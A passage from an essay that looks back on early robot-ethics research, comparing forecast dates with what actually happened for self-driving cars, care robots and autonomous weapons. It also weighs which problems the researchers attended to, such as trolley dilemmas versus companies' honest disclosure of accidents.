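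Nobody has measured how much discrimination there is now, let alone how much there would have been without the research. People rejected by a program usually can't see how it treated others, so a low number of known cases may partly reflect poor detection. Lazar's example is good evidence that researchers can improve a product soon after its release, but much weaker evidence about the effect of work done ten years earlier.

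### Problems, dates and attention

Early writers on robots were better at naming problems than at judging when and how they would arrive.

| | Problem they foresaw | Expected date | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Unclear responsibility for crashes | 2017 to 2021 | Driverless taxis in some cities by 2025 |
| Care robots | Emotional dependence, less human contact | Around 2020 | About one in ten Japanese institutions had any by 2019 |
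| Autonomous weapons | Unclear responsibility, danger to civilians | 2032 to 2042 | Russia reportedly fielded one in 2025 |

Most of the forecast dates came from companies, governments and engineers, so the ethicists were often repeating other people's mistakes. Cars and care robots were late, but a weapon with the relevant abilities seems to have arrived at least seven years early, possibly because armies accept failures that a taxi passenger or a nurse would not. A general rule such as "add ten years to every forecast" would have made the work on cars less hurried but the work on weapons much too late.

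The order in which technologies arrived also affected how much early work remained useful. Bonnefon and colleagues worried about which cars people would buy, but companies ran the first truly driverless cars as taxis, which made private buyers' preferences less important and remote staff and honest reporting more important. In care, convincing conversation became cheap before lifting people did, so the risk of emotional dependence came mainly from software without a body. Ethicists who had studied a particular product had to start again, while those who had studied a relationship, such as that between a lonely person and a machine that simulates concern, could reuse much of their work.

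The largest misjudgement was about which problems deserved attention. Millions of people considered whom a self-driving car should kill, but comparatively few considered whether its owner would tell regulators the truth about an accident. Vivid choices between lives make better surveys and newspaper articles than the duties of a remote operator. Ethicists could have guessed that disclosure would matter without forecasting the technology, because companies in many older industries had hidden accidents.

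All of this work cost little compared with developing the machines. A commission of 14 people took less than a year to write rules that shaped a national law, and even a small contribution to safer roads would justify that effort. Research on biased software took little more than a few people's time and led companies to correct products already in use. The trolley literature is harder to justify by its results, though some of its critics developed better questions while criticising it. The UN talks have taken far more time, and unless states agree on something in 2028, the main product of the talks will be a text that the countries with the most advanced weapons have not accepted.
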